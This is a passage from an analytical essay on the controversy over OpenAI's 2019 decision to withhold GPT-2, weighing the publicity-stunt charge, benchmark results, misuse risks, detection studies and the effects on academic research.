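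Some of the testimony is more credible because it is unflattering. Cameron admitted to confusion, rivalry with Google and a shortage of research. He also said that OpenAI had expected a bad reception: "it's gonna be awful — we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". Someone inventing a flattering account would probably have left out most of that. But OpenAI might still have wanted the headlines, since newspaper readers are a different audience from the researchers whose scorn it expected.

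### The money that came afterwards

In March 2019, within weeks of the announcement, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit. In July, Microsoft invested one billion dollars. Shevlane reports that onlookers presumed OpenAI had raised the alarm selfishly, to attract corporate investment. He notes that it was moving away from being a non-profit and raising capital that year.

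The restructuring strengthens the charge in one respect, because a company can't easily create a new legal structure in a few weeks. Some people at OpenAI therefore almost certainly knew in February that they would soon be looking for investors. The public didn't know this when Chollet spoke of a publicity stunt, and OpenAI looked like a non-profit that might at most hope for larger donations. By the summer, people could see that it had also needed to impress wealthy investors.

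But having a motive doesn't mean OpenAI acted on it, and neither event shows who decided to withhold GPT-2 or why. Nobody has produced a document or recollection that connects the decision with the fundraising. Cameron and Robin gave other reasons in the passages Shevlane quotes, although they were unlikely to volunteer that one. Microsoft's billion-dollar investment is even weaker evidence of why OpenAI withheld the model in February. If GPT-2 helped attract the investment, the abilities OpenAI had shown in the paper and the samples may have been enough. OpenAI also didn't keep the full model to sell, since it gave the weights away in November.

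OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 is modest evidence that withholding GPT-2 wasn't a publicity stunt. Shevlane writes that the GPT-3 paper went online in May 2020 "without fanfare from OpenAI", and that a month later the company announced its first commercial product, paid access to the model. If OpenAI had been using alarm to market its language models, it would have had more reason to do so with GPT-3, because it was about to sell access. But it may have kept quiet only because it had been mocked the year before.

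The joke about OpenAI's name became a more serious complaint once money was involved. In 2019 people used it to tease a non-profit for being too protective of its research. In February 2023 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and says he chose the name, complained that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", as Fortune (2023) reported. A month later Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, said OpenAI could no longer be called open after he read how little its 98-page paper on GPT-4 disclosed. This later secrecy is a reason to ask again whether withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, but it can't settle the question, because by 2023 OpenAI had products to protect from competitors and it may not have had the same motives in 2019.

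### Why a warning sounded like a boast

Shevlane also offers an explanation for the suspicion that doesn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI intended. A laboratory that withholds a model because of its risks has to argue that the model can do something risky that other available models can't, since withholding it would otherwise achieve nothing. But scientists also earn credit for being the first to do something. The laboratory therefore justifies its caution with roughly the same claim, "our model can do what no other can", that it would use to announce a breakthrough.

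AI researchers had particular reasons to hear the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a boast. University researchers already resented industry labs for marketing their papers better and collecting more than their share of citations. Progress in the field also tends to come in small steps spread over many papers, which makes it hard to say that any single model crossed a threshold. The steps are small partly because a paper's first and last authors get most of the credit, which discourages large teams from spending years on one project.

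One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a test of predicting words from Wikipedia by 0.8 points, "So it's dangerous now". Lipton made the same objection seriously, rejecting the implied claim that OpenAI was ahead of other laboratories. He was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to presume it was "somehow special", when he thought its work was "straight down the middle" of what others were doing and any of dozens of laboratories might have produced it within a month or two. He did accept that machine-written text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to imitate the style of particular product reviewers.

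Agarwal reports that some people called the decision a publicity stunt because GPT-2 involved no new algorithm. This is a poor inference, since a model can acquire a worrying ability through size alone, and OpenAI had openly described GPT-2 as a larger version of its predecessor. But the inference is understandable in a field that gives credit for new methods. These critics reasoned that without a new method, the fuss had to be about something other than science.

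Shevlane's point makes the researchers' suspicion weak evidence of a stunt, because they would probably have accused even an entirely sincere laboratory of hype. But the point doesn't clear OpenAI, since a laboratory that warns the world about its own work gains prestige whether or not it wants to. Outsiders have good reason to ask such a laboratory for more evidence than OpenAI gave them.

### Ryan Lowe's answer

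Some opponents of the decision didn't question OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in The Gradient by Stanford NLP researcher Hugh Zhang, urged the company to release the full model but also thanked it for its "deliberate thought" and its willingness to discuss research ethics. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University in Montreal, gave the fullest reply to the publicity charge in his post *OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He disclosed near the top that he had interned at OpenAI from February to August 2017 and knew some of the people involved.

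Lowe began with the critics' theory that OpenAI knew newspapers would give its research more space if they could write that AI was dangerous. According to this theory, it withheld the model to attract sensational stories, which made it better known and its work on AI safety look more valuable. Lowe conceded much of this. He agreed that OpenAI clearly cared about its public image and was courting journalists, since it had given them access to GPT-2. He added that, as a non-profit, it stood to gain even more from publicity than other industrial laboratories, because fame probably brought donations. He also admitted that he did not know whether influence and money were its main motives.

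He was inclined to believe the company anyway because, as a former intern, he knew many of its staff personally. This is weak evidence, and he didn't present it as more than that. His reaction to the model is more useful. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. The unicorn story shocked him, and he thought that a colleague shown it a day before the announcement would not have believed a machine had written it. He knew the field and accepted that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm, but its output still astonished him. OpenAI's staff could have been sincerely alarmed for the same reason.

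Lowe thought many researchers were reluctant to credit OpenAI with good intentions because they already disliked it. They saw it as holier-than-thou and expecting to save the world, as fear-mongering and obsessed with superhuman AI, or as a vehicle for Musk's ego. Lowe found "grains of truth" in these views, though he pointed out that Musk had left the board. He also agreed that the publicity big laboratories received was unfair to researchers elsewhere.

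The sarcasm disappointed Lowe more than the suspicion did. He feared that students who saw a famous researcher laughing at "those nerds who are not releasing their silly ML model" would adopt the contempt without thinking about the question, as he had adopted such judgements himself as a master's student. He cited one researcher who had praised DeepMind as more socially responsible for releasing WaveNet, a program that produces very realistic speech, without any such fuss. Lowe drew nearly the opposite lesson, because other laboratories had also produced work that they might have had reason to withhold, and nobody outside knew what standards they applied.

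His main argument was that the issues OpenAI raised deserved serious attention even if the company's chief motive was greed or hype, because researchers would sooner or later build something that people could use to do real harm. That is right about the general question of what to publish, but less convincing about GPT-2 itself. Outsiders couldn't examine the full model in February 2019, so they had to rely on OpenAI's own judgement of the risk, and how far they could rely on it depended partly on the company's motives.

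## Was GPT-2 as dangerous as OpenAI suggested?

In February 2019, outsiders had little evidence for judging the risk besides a table of test scores and a collection of samples. Many NLP researchers concluded from the scores that GPT-2 was nothing special. If they were right, OpenAI's worry was hard to understand, because anyone who wanted to produce fake text could already download models nearly as good. EFF pointed out that researchers had fully open-sourced most of the past year's large improvements in language modelling.

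### One table, two conclusions

Most of the scores in OpenAI's table were perplexities. Perplexity measures how much a real text surprises a language model. A researcher gives the model a text, records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next, and combines these probabilities into a single number:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})} \right)^{1/n}$$

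Suppose a text has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The reciprocals are 2, 4 and 8, which multiply to 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. A score of 4 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would score 1, so lower is better.

These are some of the results that OpenAI published with the announcement:

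| Test | Measure | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 17.48 | 18.3 | unknown |
| WikiText-2 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 18.34 | 39.14 | unknown |
| LAMBADA | Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.6 | 99 | about 1–2 |
| LAMBADA | Accuracy (higher is better) | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Accuracy (higher is better) | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |

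The researcher's joke about 0.8 points referred to GPT-2's result on WikiText-103, a large set of good Wikipedia articles. Google's Transformer-XL had held the record with a perplexity of 18.3 (lower is better). GPT-2 raised the typical probability given to the correct next word from about 5.5% to 5.7%. In April, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause et al., 2019) reported beating GPT-2's record by letting Transformer-XL adapt to the text it had just read, which lowered its perplexity to 16.4. Someone who looked only at this test could reasonably wonder why GPT-2 caused so much concern.

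LAMBADA suggests something quite different. Its makers chose passages from novels in which people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. A model therefore has to keep track of what happened several sentences earlier. GPT-2 cut the perplexity from 99 to 8.6, which means the typical probability of the right word rose from about 1% to about 12%.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, relied on this result when he answered Hugh Zhang's plea for the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He complained that people kept dismissing the whole discussion by saying GPT-2 was barely better than what came before. LAMBADA had defeated earlier systems, he wrote, and one recent Transformer design had scored only 136 on it, worse than a paper from 2016. He also thought critics had misread the WikiText-103 result. Transformer-XL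 had trained on that very collection of articles, while GPT-2 had not trained on it at all and still won. (He acknowledged that between 2 and 9% of the WikiText data overlapped with GPT-2's training text.)

Each side cited the benchmark result that suited it. The gap on WikiText-103 understates the advance, for the reason Zelikman gave, but the gap on LAMBADA overstates it. The previous perplexity record on LAMBADA was by then more than two years old, and in accuracy, a simpler measure, GPT-2 beat the previous record by only four percentage points and remained more than thirty points below people. The gap on WikiText-2 also overstates the advance, because that collection is much smaller and gave earlier models far less to learn from.

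Zhang's technical objection, which was better than the joke, was that Google's researchers had tested whether BERT's design helped independently of its size, while OpenAI had published no such comparison for GPT-2. OpenAI also hadn't fine-tuned the model, so nobody could compare it directly with existing systems on tasks such as summarising. Size did not guarantee a good score. An independent copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored a poor 109 on LAMBADA, and in *Addendum* its maker acknowledged problems with its quality.

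Zachary Lipton did not dispute that GPT-2 was good, but he described the work as "science-as-usual" and the results as "interesting but not surprising". In the post that Zeus News reproduced, he placed it in a sequence of similar work. In 2018 the Allen Institute's ELMo had shown that a large language model could improve many other language programs, and BERT had followed with a slightly different training task. In December a Google team had applied the same kind of network to piano music. Lipton, who has a background as a musician and seldom gets excited about machine-made music, was surprised by how well the pieces held together over time. GPT-2's prose seemed to him to hold together in the same way.

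It is fair to say that GPT-2 involved no real leap in the algorithm. Howard agreed with the academics on this but thought they had missed the point. He wrote that academic publishing in the field rewards technical novelty, whereas other people care about what a technology will do to them, and that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He also argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something can be done. By that standard, OpenAI had shown something "fundamentally qualitatively different" without inventing a new method.

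Lipton's argument weakens any claim that GPT-2 was uniquely dangerous, but it can't show that the model was safe. Lipton did not think it could, since he had regarded machine-written text as a risk to society for years. Judging whether GPT-2 wrote well enough to help a liar or a spammer requires looking at its output.

### How good was the writing?

Zhang went through the opening of the unicorn story line by line. The first sentence gives the animals a single "distinctive horn", and the next gives them four. The prompt presents the discovery as recent news, but in the model's third sentence the mystery has lasted almost two centuries. Zhang expected readers to accuse him of nitpicking, but he argued that the mistakes show that the program does not understand what it writes. He also argued that fluent nonsense is old. Programmers had long since built generators of postmodernist essays and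 mathematical papers, which produce grammatical text with no meaning.

OpenAI had disclosed how many attempts each sample took, but he noticed that someone had also chosen the prompts. A story about unicorns that speak English was a forgiving choice, because a sentence that would look absurd in a report on a council meeting can pass in a story that is already absurd. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it was engaging in "some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed the samples were not too unrepresentative. Lowe, who was otherwise impressed, wanted to know how many prompts the company had tried.

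Zhang corrected part of his criticism after Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, told him that he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples. Zhang changed his article and published a correction saying that the right samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories". He still found the raw samples incoherent in places and thought that none of the text OpenAI had shown was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. But he also said that GPT-2 wrote better than any other language model he had seen.

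A sample from Transformer-XL helps explain why people who compared its prose with GPT-2's were more impressed by GPT-2 than people who compared the models' perplexities. Transformer-XL's developers published the sample without selection, and *Mrs. Transformer-XL Tittlemouse*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, later reproduced it. The sample is an invented encyclopedia entry for a real children's book by Beatrix Potter. It gives the author "two nieces, Petunia and Petunia", and makes Mrs. Tittlemouse first a kitten and then a pet rabbit. She kills Mr. Tittlemouse by stuffing a rope up his nose, after which his wife rescues her. The entry has the tone and layout of Wikipedia, but its characters become inconsistent within a sentence or two. GPT-2's unselected samples were also muddled, but its better stories kept a main character consistent for a page.

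Zelikman made a similar comparison with a story generator that Facebook had published in 2018. The scientists in a much shorter story it generated couldn't decide whether they had found a virus, a chemical or a monster. Lowe wrote that he would have been moderately impressed if a model had merely remembered Jorge Pérez's name to the end of GPT-2's unicorn story.

Some researchers suspected that GPT-2 had memorised templates from its enormous training text and was filling them in. Lowe thought the GPT-2 paper had answered this concern fairly convincingly. Radford and colleagues had measured how many word sequences the model's samples shared with the training text, and found less overlap than for human-written pages they had kept out of training.

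How often GPT-2 failed matters more to a would-be abuser than how good its best sample was. OpenAI had estimated that it failed about half the time on familiar subjects. Max Woolf, who used GPT-2 to write humorous tweets, estimated that only 5–10% of them were usable, compared with 30–40% from a later model, and Woolf considered even the higher rate "patently unsuitable for a production application". The two estimates don't conflict, because being funny is harder than being plausible.

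These figures suggest how much work it would have taken to misuse GPT-2. Someone who could use half the output would have had to read two drafts, on average, to get a usable one, and someone who could use 5–10% would have had to read ten to twenty. Writing a tweet by hand would often have been quicker. Only someone willing to post everything unread could have produced unlimited text, and much of it would have been odd.

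### Would better fake text have mattered?

Delip Rao, the text-generation expert, doubted that the quality of the prose made much difference. He told Vincent that people who make fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories, and "You don't need fancy machine learning for that." He also said that spam filters consider many signals, including the sender's internet address and recent activity, so they can still identify a spammer who writes well.

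Zelikman accepted much of this about news articles. A fake story doesn't need to be consistent or even convincing, he wrote, as long as it roughly repeats its headline. He was more worried about astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support for a cause. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, somebody flooded it with fake ones. They were detected because nearly all of them followed the same format. Hiring people to write more varied comments would have been slow and expensive, but a model like GPT-2 could generate them at almost no cost.

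This avoids Rao's objection, because a thousand fake citizens, unlike fake news stories, can't all use the same words. It also makes GPT-2's worst weakness, its incoherence over several paragraphs, less important, since most online comments are only a sentence or two long. Rao's remark about spam filters still applies to some extent, because each fake citizen also needs a believable account. Zelikman acknowledged that checks on identity and behaviour would help for a while.

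Howard feared the same thing on a larger scale. He had told The Verge, in a passage Zelikman quoted, that people could now fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". In his own post he wrote that he was sure somebody would use the model maliciously, most likely a foreign government. Lowe explained that sheer numbers might work because people are heavily influenced by how many others around them seem to hold a view, even a senseless one. A machine could let a group that can't afford thousands of paid commenters run a large campaign, and a government that already employs them run a far larger one.

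But Lowe was careful to ask first about an imaginary model that could write unlimited text of human quality with a chosen message. GPT-2 was not such a model. Users could set the subject with a prompt and, after fine-tuning, choose something as simple as a star rating, but they couldn't rely on the model to produce a sustained argument for a particular point. Howard's statement that people already had the technology is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of how often the model failed.

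Zhang asked what kind of danger GPT-2 posed. He divided risky technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which do physical damage, and deceptive ones, which work on people's minds. He argued that society can protect itself from the first kind only by tightly restricting materials and knowledge, but that the second kind loses most of its power once the public knows about it. "Bullets do not discriminate on one's beliefs," he wrote, whereas he thought someone who knows about photo editing won't be fooled by a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear.

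Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. Stalin's censors removed his executed enemies from official photographs and altered the slogans on protesters' signs, at a time when few people knew this was possible. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and thirty years on society had come through fairly well, which Zhang attributed to everybody knowing about it. He expected public awareness to protect people from machine-written text too, so he wanted OpenAI to release the model and publicize its abilities as widely as possible. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date for an especially risky deceptive technology.

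Zelikman replied that text differs from photography because pictures have mostly supported what people say in words, so readers who stop trusting words have little left to fall back on. He then considered how people might adapt. Websites could end anonymity, but only about 0.1% of Twitter's users were verified at the time. People could trust only those they know, but that would formalise echo chambers and make open forums pointless. They could write longer texts than a machine can manage, but hardly anyone wants to write an essay in every comment, and better models would soon catch up.

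The Photoshop argument has other problems. Some of the harm on OpenAI's list doesn't depend on deceiving anybody. A person who receives hundreds of abusive messages suffers even if she knows that a program wrote them, and people used openly released deepfake software to make pornography of women without their consent, which humiliates the victim whether or not viewers believe it. Awareness does harm too, because a reader who has learned to suspect every comment will also disbelieve real people. The public can also learn that machines write fluently without having the weights. Many people learned this from OpenAI's samples and the headlines within a week, while the full model was still private.

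Zhang's case for openness also resembles a familiar argument from computer security, that publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which Shevlane wrote with Allan Dafoe, started from the GPT-2 dispute and concluded that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI, since nobody can patch people's readiness to believe what they read.

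Rao was probably right about misleading news articles, the first item on OpenAI's list and the subject of most headlines. Zelikman had the more serious worry, fake public opinion, which few headlines mentioned. But in February neither could say how convincing readers would find GPT-2's text or how easily a program could detect it.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

By the end of the year, OpenAI had some answers from several studies it worked on with outside researchers. It reported the results in August and November, in two blog posts and the two editions of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

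Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that in their first survey, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated several versions of the text and chosen which ones to show, to imitate how a disinformation team would probably work, so the result measures what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. It suggests that such an editor could have come fairly close to the credibility of a major newspaper. OpenAI said the result made the company more cautious.

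For the November release, the Cornell researchers compared the different sizes of the model. Readers gave the text a credibility score out of 10:

| Version | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| Medium (355 million parameters) | 6.07 |
| Large (774 million) | 6.72 |
| Full (1.5 billion) | 6.91 |

The large version scored 0.65 points higher than the medium version, and the full version scored only 0.19 points higher than the large one, although each had roughly twice as many parameters as the version before it. OpenAI called the last gain marginal and gave it as a reason for releasing the full model. By this measure, the large version, which had been public since August, was already nearly as convincing as the full one.

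Neither survey tested whether the articles changed anyone's opinion, or whether people would have shared them. In an article for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, researchers reported that readers could spot grammatical and factual errors in machine-written stories and still conclude that the stories were authentic. If readers forgive errors, a fake story doesn't have to be coherent to deceive them, which supports Rao and undermines the comfort that Zhang took from GPT-2's mistakes.

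The difficulty of detecting GPT-2's text depended on the model's size and on how it chose its words. Solaiman and colleagues first tested a very simple detector based on the words and pairs of words in a text. When the model chose from all possible next words or word fragments, the detector classified 88% of texts correctly for the small version but only 74% for the full one, where guessing would have given 50%. When the model chose from only the 40 most likely options, as it had for OpenAI's published samples, the figures were 97% and 93%. A forger could therefore make the text harder to detect by changing a setting, though its quality would suffer somewhat.

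OpenAI then trained a neural network to distinguish the full model's text from human-written web pages. The network detected the model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought was not good enough to use alone. In August the company had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99% accuracy.

Even an accurate detector can flag many real comments when machine-written ones are rare. Imagine a website with a million comments, of which 10,000 come from a machine, and a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the fakes but also flags 49,500 comments by real people, so about five in six of the comments it flags are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 fakes and wrongly flag 990 real comments. Fine-tuning the model made detection harder, and OpenAI conceded that anyone with a copy of its detector could use it to practise evading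 detection. These results support Zelikman's fear that machine-written comments would be hard to filter out by their wording. They are weaker evidence about filters that also look at accounts and their behaviour.

For the study of extremism, the terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. The researchers also ran the text through Grover, a system that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to write and detect fake news. Grover missed most of the propaganda, but it rarely labelled real text as fake. If it flagged even a tenth or a fifth of the posts from one source, an investigator would therefore have good reason to be suspicious.

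This experiment showed that an extremist with some technical skill could adapt the model, but not that the output would recruit anyone or that extremist groups were short of propaganda. As Rao did with fake news, one can ask what GPT-2 would have added to what these groups already wrote themselves.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: amateurs with few resources, people with moderate programming skill who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state-backed hackers. They watched online forums where members of the first two groups might make plans, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had faded by mid-May, but no direct misuse and no sharing of malicious code on a notable scale. The people who discussed misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning.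 OpenAI, which had briefed the press, thought that press coverage had prompted the discussion.

In November OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This counts against the more alarming predictions, particularly Howard's expectation that release would quickly bring malicious use. But OpenAI had good reason to include the qualifiers "strong" and "so far". A state-backed group would not have discussed its plans on an open forum, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not see what such groups were doing. The full model was also not public during the search. Forum users could download the small version for nine months, the medium one for about six and the large one for less than three. One would expect the same result whether GPT-2 was harmless or holding back the full version had worked.

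The small difference in credibility between the two largest versions makes the second explanation less likely. If the full model had been a serious danger, the second-largest version should have been nearly as dangerous, and it was available to abusers from August. But three months is a short time to build a propaganda operation. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had chosen a staged release for Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

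GPT-2 could also cause harm by producing biased text, even for users with no malicious intent. OpenAI's February post had mentioned biased language alongside deceptive and abusive language, and the company later tested GPT-2 for biases about gender, race and religion. It found enough to publish a warning document with the model, but described its tests as far from comprehensive. People publicly debating the model's dangers had almost ignored this problem.

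### The stronger models that followed

OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once their output became more reliable and coherent. This claim was more modest than the one most readers had taken from the February announcement, and it meant the danger would come mainly from later systems.

At least one misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list, automating abusive posts, did happen with a later and larger model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and had it post there. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, said he could have defended a limited and rigorous experiment, but questioned why he had made the model public and given up control of what others did with it. Kilcher was not running a political campaign, but he showed that one person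 could automate abusive posts.

Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 warning, later became less confident about the timing of such forecasts. In 2019, he had estimated one or two years for disinformation. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay Clark wrote while at Anthropic, in which he says that someone may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of being right about when.

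Later cases of machine-written abuse do not prove that OpenAI was right about GPT-2, because the same schemes might not have worked with it. The later programs differ in the respects that mattered most in 2019. They fail less often, so an operator can discard fewer drafts or stop reading them altogether, and they follow instructions, so the operator can choose the message. Kilcher's model may be the closest case, since an abusive forum post needs neither accuracy nor a sustained argument, but it was also several times larger than GPT-2.

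The years since November 2019, when the full model became available to anyone, are also less informative about GPT-2 than they seem, because better programs soon gave abusers little reason to choose it. Willison noted in 2024 that a person could train a similar model from scratch for about $20, and that much larger ones were freely available. OpenAI no longer considers GPT-2 a threat, and Sam Altman gave the company's plainest verdict in April 2026, when he said the worry about its weights was misplaced. But the most relevant period is the short one before those replacements arrived, and the best evidence from it is OpenAI's own search, which found people discussing misuse but no one who had managed it.

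## Did withholding the model harm reproducibility and academic research?

OpenAI ran most of the studies of GPT-2's danger, alone or with partners it chose, and hardly anyone else could repeat them until November 2019. Academics had objected to this dependence on OpenAI from the start. Howard described the reaction of academic NLP researchers as mostly negative.

Critics tended to conflate several things that researchers do with other people's models. Researchers check that a model performs as its makers say, build on it (for instance, by fine-tuning it for a new task), and study what harm it could do and how to prevent it. OpenAI's February 2019 release helped with each of these to a different degree.

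### Checking OpenAI's results

Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient that open code keeps research honest. In a field "littered with broken promises", he wrote, researchers must be able to test extraordinary claims for themselves. He didn't suspect OpenAI of cheating, and he thought nobody would question this result, because the laboratory had earned its reputation with earlier work that anyone could inspect. But he worried that less scrupulous people might copy its example, writing that "even if you do not lie, others will". VentureBeat wrote that the wider community could not fully verify or replicate the results.

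Outsiders could verify some of OpenAI's results. The technical paper gave scores on public tests for all four sizes of the model, and anyone could download the small model, run it on the same tests and compare the results. A match would have been decent evidence that OpenAI had measured properly. But the record scores that made the news came from the full model, and readers had to trust the company on those. They also had to trust that nobody had cherry-picked the raw samples.

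With a model's weights, people can check even minor details such as its parameter count. OpenAI misstated that number for all four versions of GPT-2. Outsiders could have caught the mistake in the small model from February, but not in the full model until November, when they got its weights.

The lack of access to the training text, WebText, was a bigger obstacle. Researchers needed to know how much of each test also appeared in WebText to judge how far GPT-2 had memorised its answers. Radford and colleagues had measured this overlap, but nobody else could repeat the measurement without the dataset. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI published part of WebText in May and later released a list of the dataset's 1,000 largest sources.

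The release of the full model in November 2019 ended the problem with the scores, but it didn't let anyone repeat the experiment from the beginning, as strict reproducibility requires. Shevlane quotes a leader of a Stanford research initiative who complained in August 2021 that GPT-2 was public but the code for training it was not. This harm to reproducibility outlasted the staged release and had less to do with fear of misuse, since by then anyone could download the finished model.

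### Building on the model

Zhang also argued that AI had advanced quickly partly because researchers could extend one another's work "in the blink of an eye" instead of rebuilding it from scratch. EFF pointed to Google's BERT, which was less than half a year old and had already set off "massive waves" of further research.

Anima Anandkumar told Vincent that OpenAI's decision had "put academics at a big disadvantage". In the panel discussion that VentureBeat reported, she said it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources, while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model. She argued that most academics couldn't afford the computing, but a government running a propaganda campaign easily could.

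She was right about the harm of withholding a model's weights. Publishing them lets people with no computing budget benefit from the laboratory's, so withholding them leaves the poorest researchers furthest behind.

Withholding GPT-2 mainly hurt researchers who worked on generating text. They had only the small model until May 2019, and the full one came nine months late. Shevlane notes that many other uses of language models, such as sorting and searching text, don't involve generating it. For these, GPT-2 was at best marginally better than BERT, which anyone could download.

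Researchers and developers found many uses for the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues list Grammarly's work on grammar correction, several dialogue systems, a prototype that answered medical questions, and Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool trained on about two million files from GitHub. The software company Hugging Face got the small model to run on iPhones. In May, a developer named Adam King put the released models on a website, Talk to Transformer, where anybody could try them. This partly answered Zhang's worry that without open code the public would never see such work.

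OpenAI compiled this list while arguing for its own release strategy. The list shows that the smaller models were useful, but not what the same people would have built with the full one. There is even less evidence that withholding the full model did harm. In the remarks that Vincent and VentureBeat reported, Anandkumar did not name a student or project that the decision had harmed. Her claim was a reasonable prediction rather than a finding, because she made it within weeks of the announcement, when there had been little time for harm to appear.

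OpenAI made the wait needlessly worse by giving no release date for the full model. A doctoral student who wanted it in February couldn't tell whether to wait a few months, build a substitute, or choose another topic.

### Would other laboratories follow?

Zhang and EFF also feared that the decision would make other laboratories less open. Zhang wrote that OpenAI's openness had inspired other laboratories, and that they "may follow suit" if it changed course. EFF explained that companies already have commercial reasons to keep data and code private, and that the expectation that they will publish is one of the few pressures on them to share. Without that expectation, EFF foresaw "an arms race between corporate giants" instead of a shared research effort.

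Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook followed OpenAI, each quietly withholding at least one system on grounds of risk over the next year or so. In January 2020 Google researchers described a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot and said they were still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing it. Soon afterwards Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter language model but did not release its weights. Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, attributed Microsoft's choice to concerns about machine-written text, but Shevlane couldn't interview the researchers responsible for these projects.

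Researchers continued to share their models, though. Facebook researchers released RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, in the summer of 2019, and OpenAI used it that autumn to build its best detector of GPT-2's text. Zhang was right that other laboratories would imitate OpenAI, but it is hard to say how much of their later secrecy came from OpenAI's example, because they also had products to protect.

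### The grievance behind the complaint

University researchers had reasons to be angry before GPT-2. Shevlane reports that large companies wrote roughly 10% of the papers at prestigious conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML in 2000, and roughly 30% in 2019. An interviewee he calls Kahl had considered in 2016 whether to go into academia or join a company. Kahl said that universities and companies were building basically the same systems then, and the companies' versions were just larger. By 2021 Kahl thought companies could do research that was "qualitatively different" from anything possible at a university.

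Money is only part of the reason. Cameron recalled a senior engineer at a North American university explaining that universities spread their costs over many papers, so they find it very hard to spend millions of dollars on a project that produces only one.

Kahl and Cameron were speaking mainly about GPT-3, which cost far more to train than GPT-2. Their remarks are good evidence of a widening gap, but not of any effect of withholding GPT-2. Most students could not afford to train a copy of GPT-2, but a well-funded university laboratory could.

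Shevlane thinks the GPT-2 decision also offended many researchers, because OpenAI gave academics no special standing. AI researchers usually share their work with one another, and the public can download it too. With GPT-2, OpenAI first considered whether each version was safe to release to the public, and nearly all researchers had to wait along with everybody else. Shevlane thinks the offense was greater because journalists had already used the full model.

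The researchers also thought they were the right people to judge the model. Alexis, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Shevlane that he tends to doubt other people's advances "unless I can probe it and test it myself". Bellamy, a postdoctoral researcher, argued that nobody can learn what good or harm a model can do until many people have tried different things with it.

Shevlane is sympathetic to this but notes that it was also convenient for researchers. They want to write papers about the systems everyone is discussing, so they have an interest in treating a model's danger as a technical question that they can answer by experimenting on it. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, similarly said that AI researchers could help a lot with detecting machine-written text, but that none of them had "a clue" how somebody might use such text to topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI consulted disinformation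 experts on that question.

### Did outsiders need the model to build defences?

EFF argued that by withholding GPT-2, OpenAI blocked independent researchers from working on defences against it. Of all the complaints, this one challenged OpenAI most directly, because OpenAI had withheld the model on the grounds that it was dangerous, and if it was, people needed those defences.

Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, strongly agreed. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane, because an adversary would eventually build something better and researchers would have no way to counter it. His team's fake-news model, Grover, seemed to prove his point, since its largest version recognised text from Grover models 92% of the time. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen,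 who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, said that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people from copying the model. His reason was that such models were the best available tools for identifying their own output.

OpenAI's experiments in the autumn contradicted the claim that researchers needed a model's weights to build a good detector of its text. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which isn't designed to write text, and found it consistently better at spotting GPT-2's prose than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

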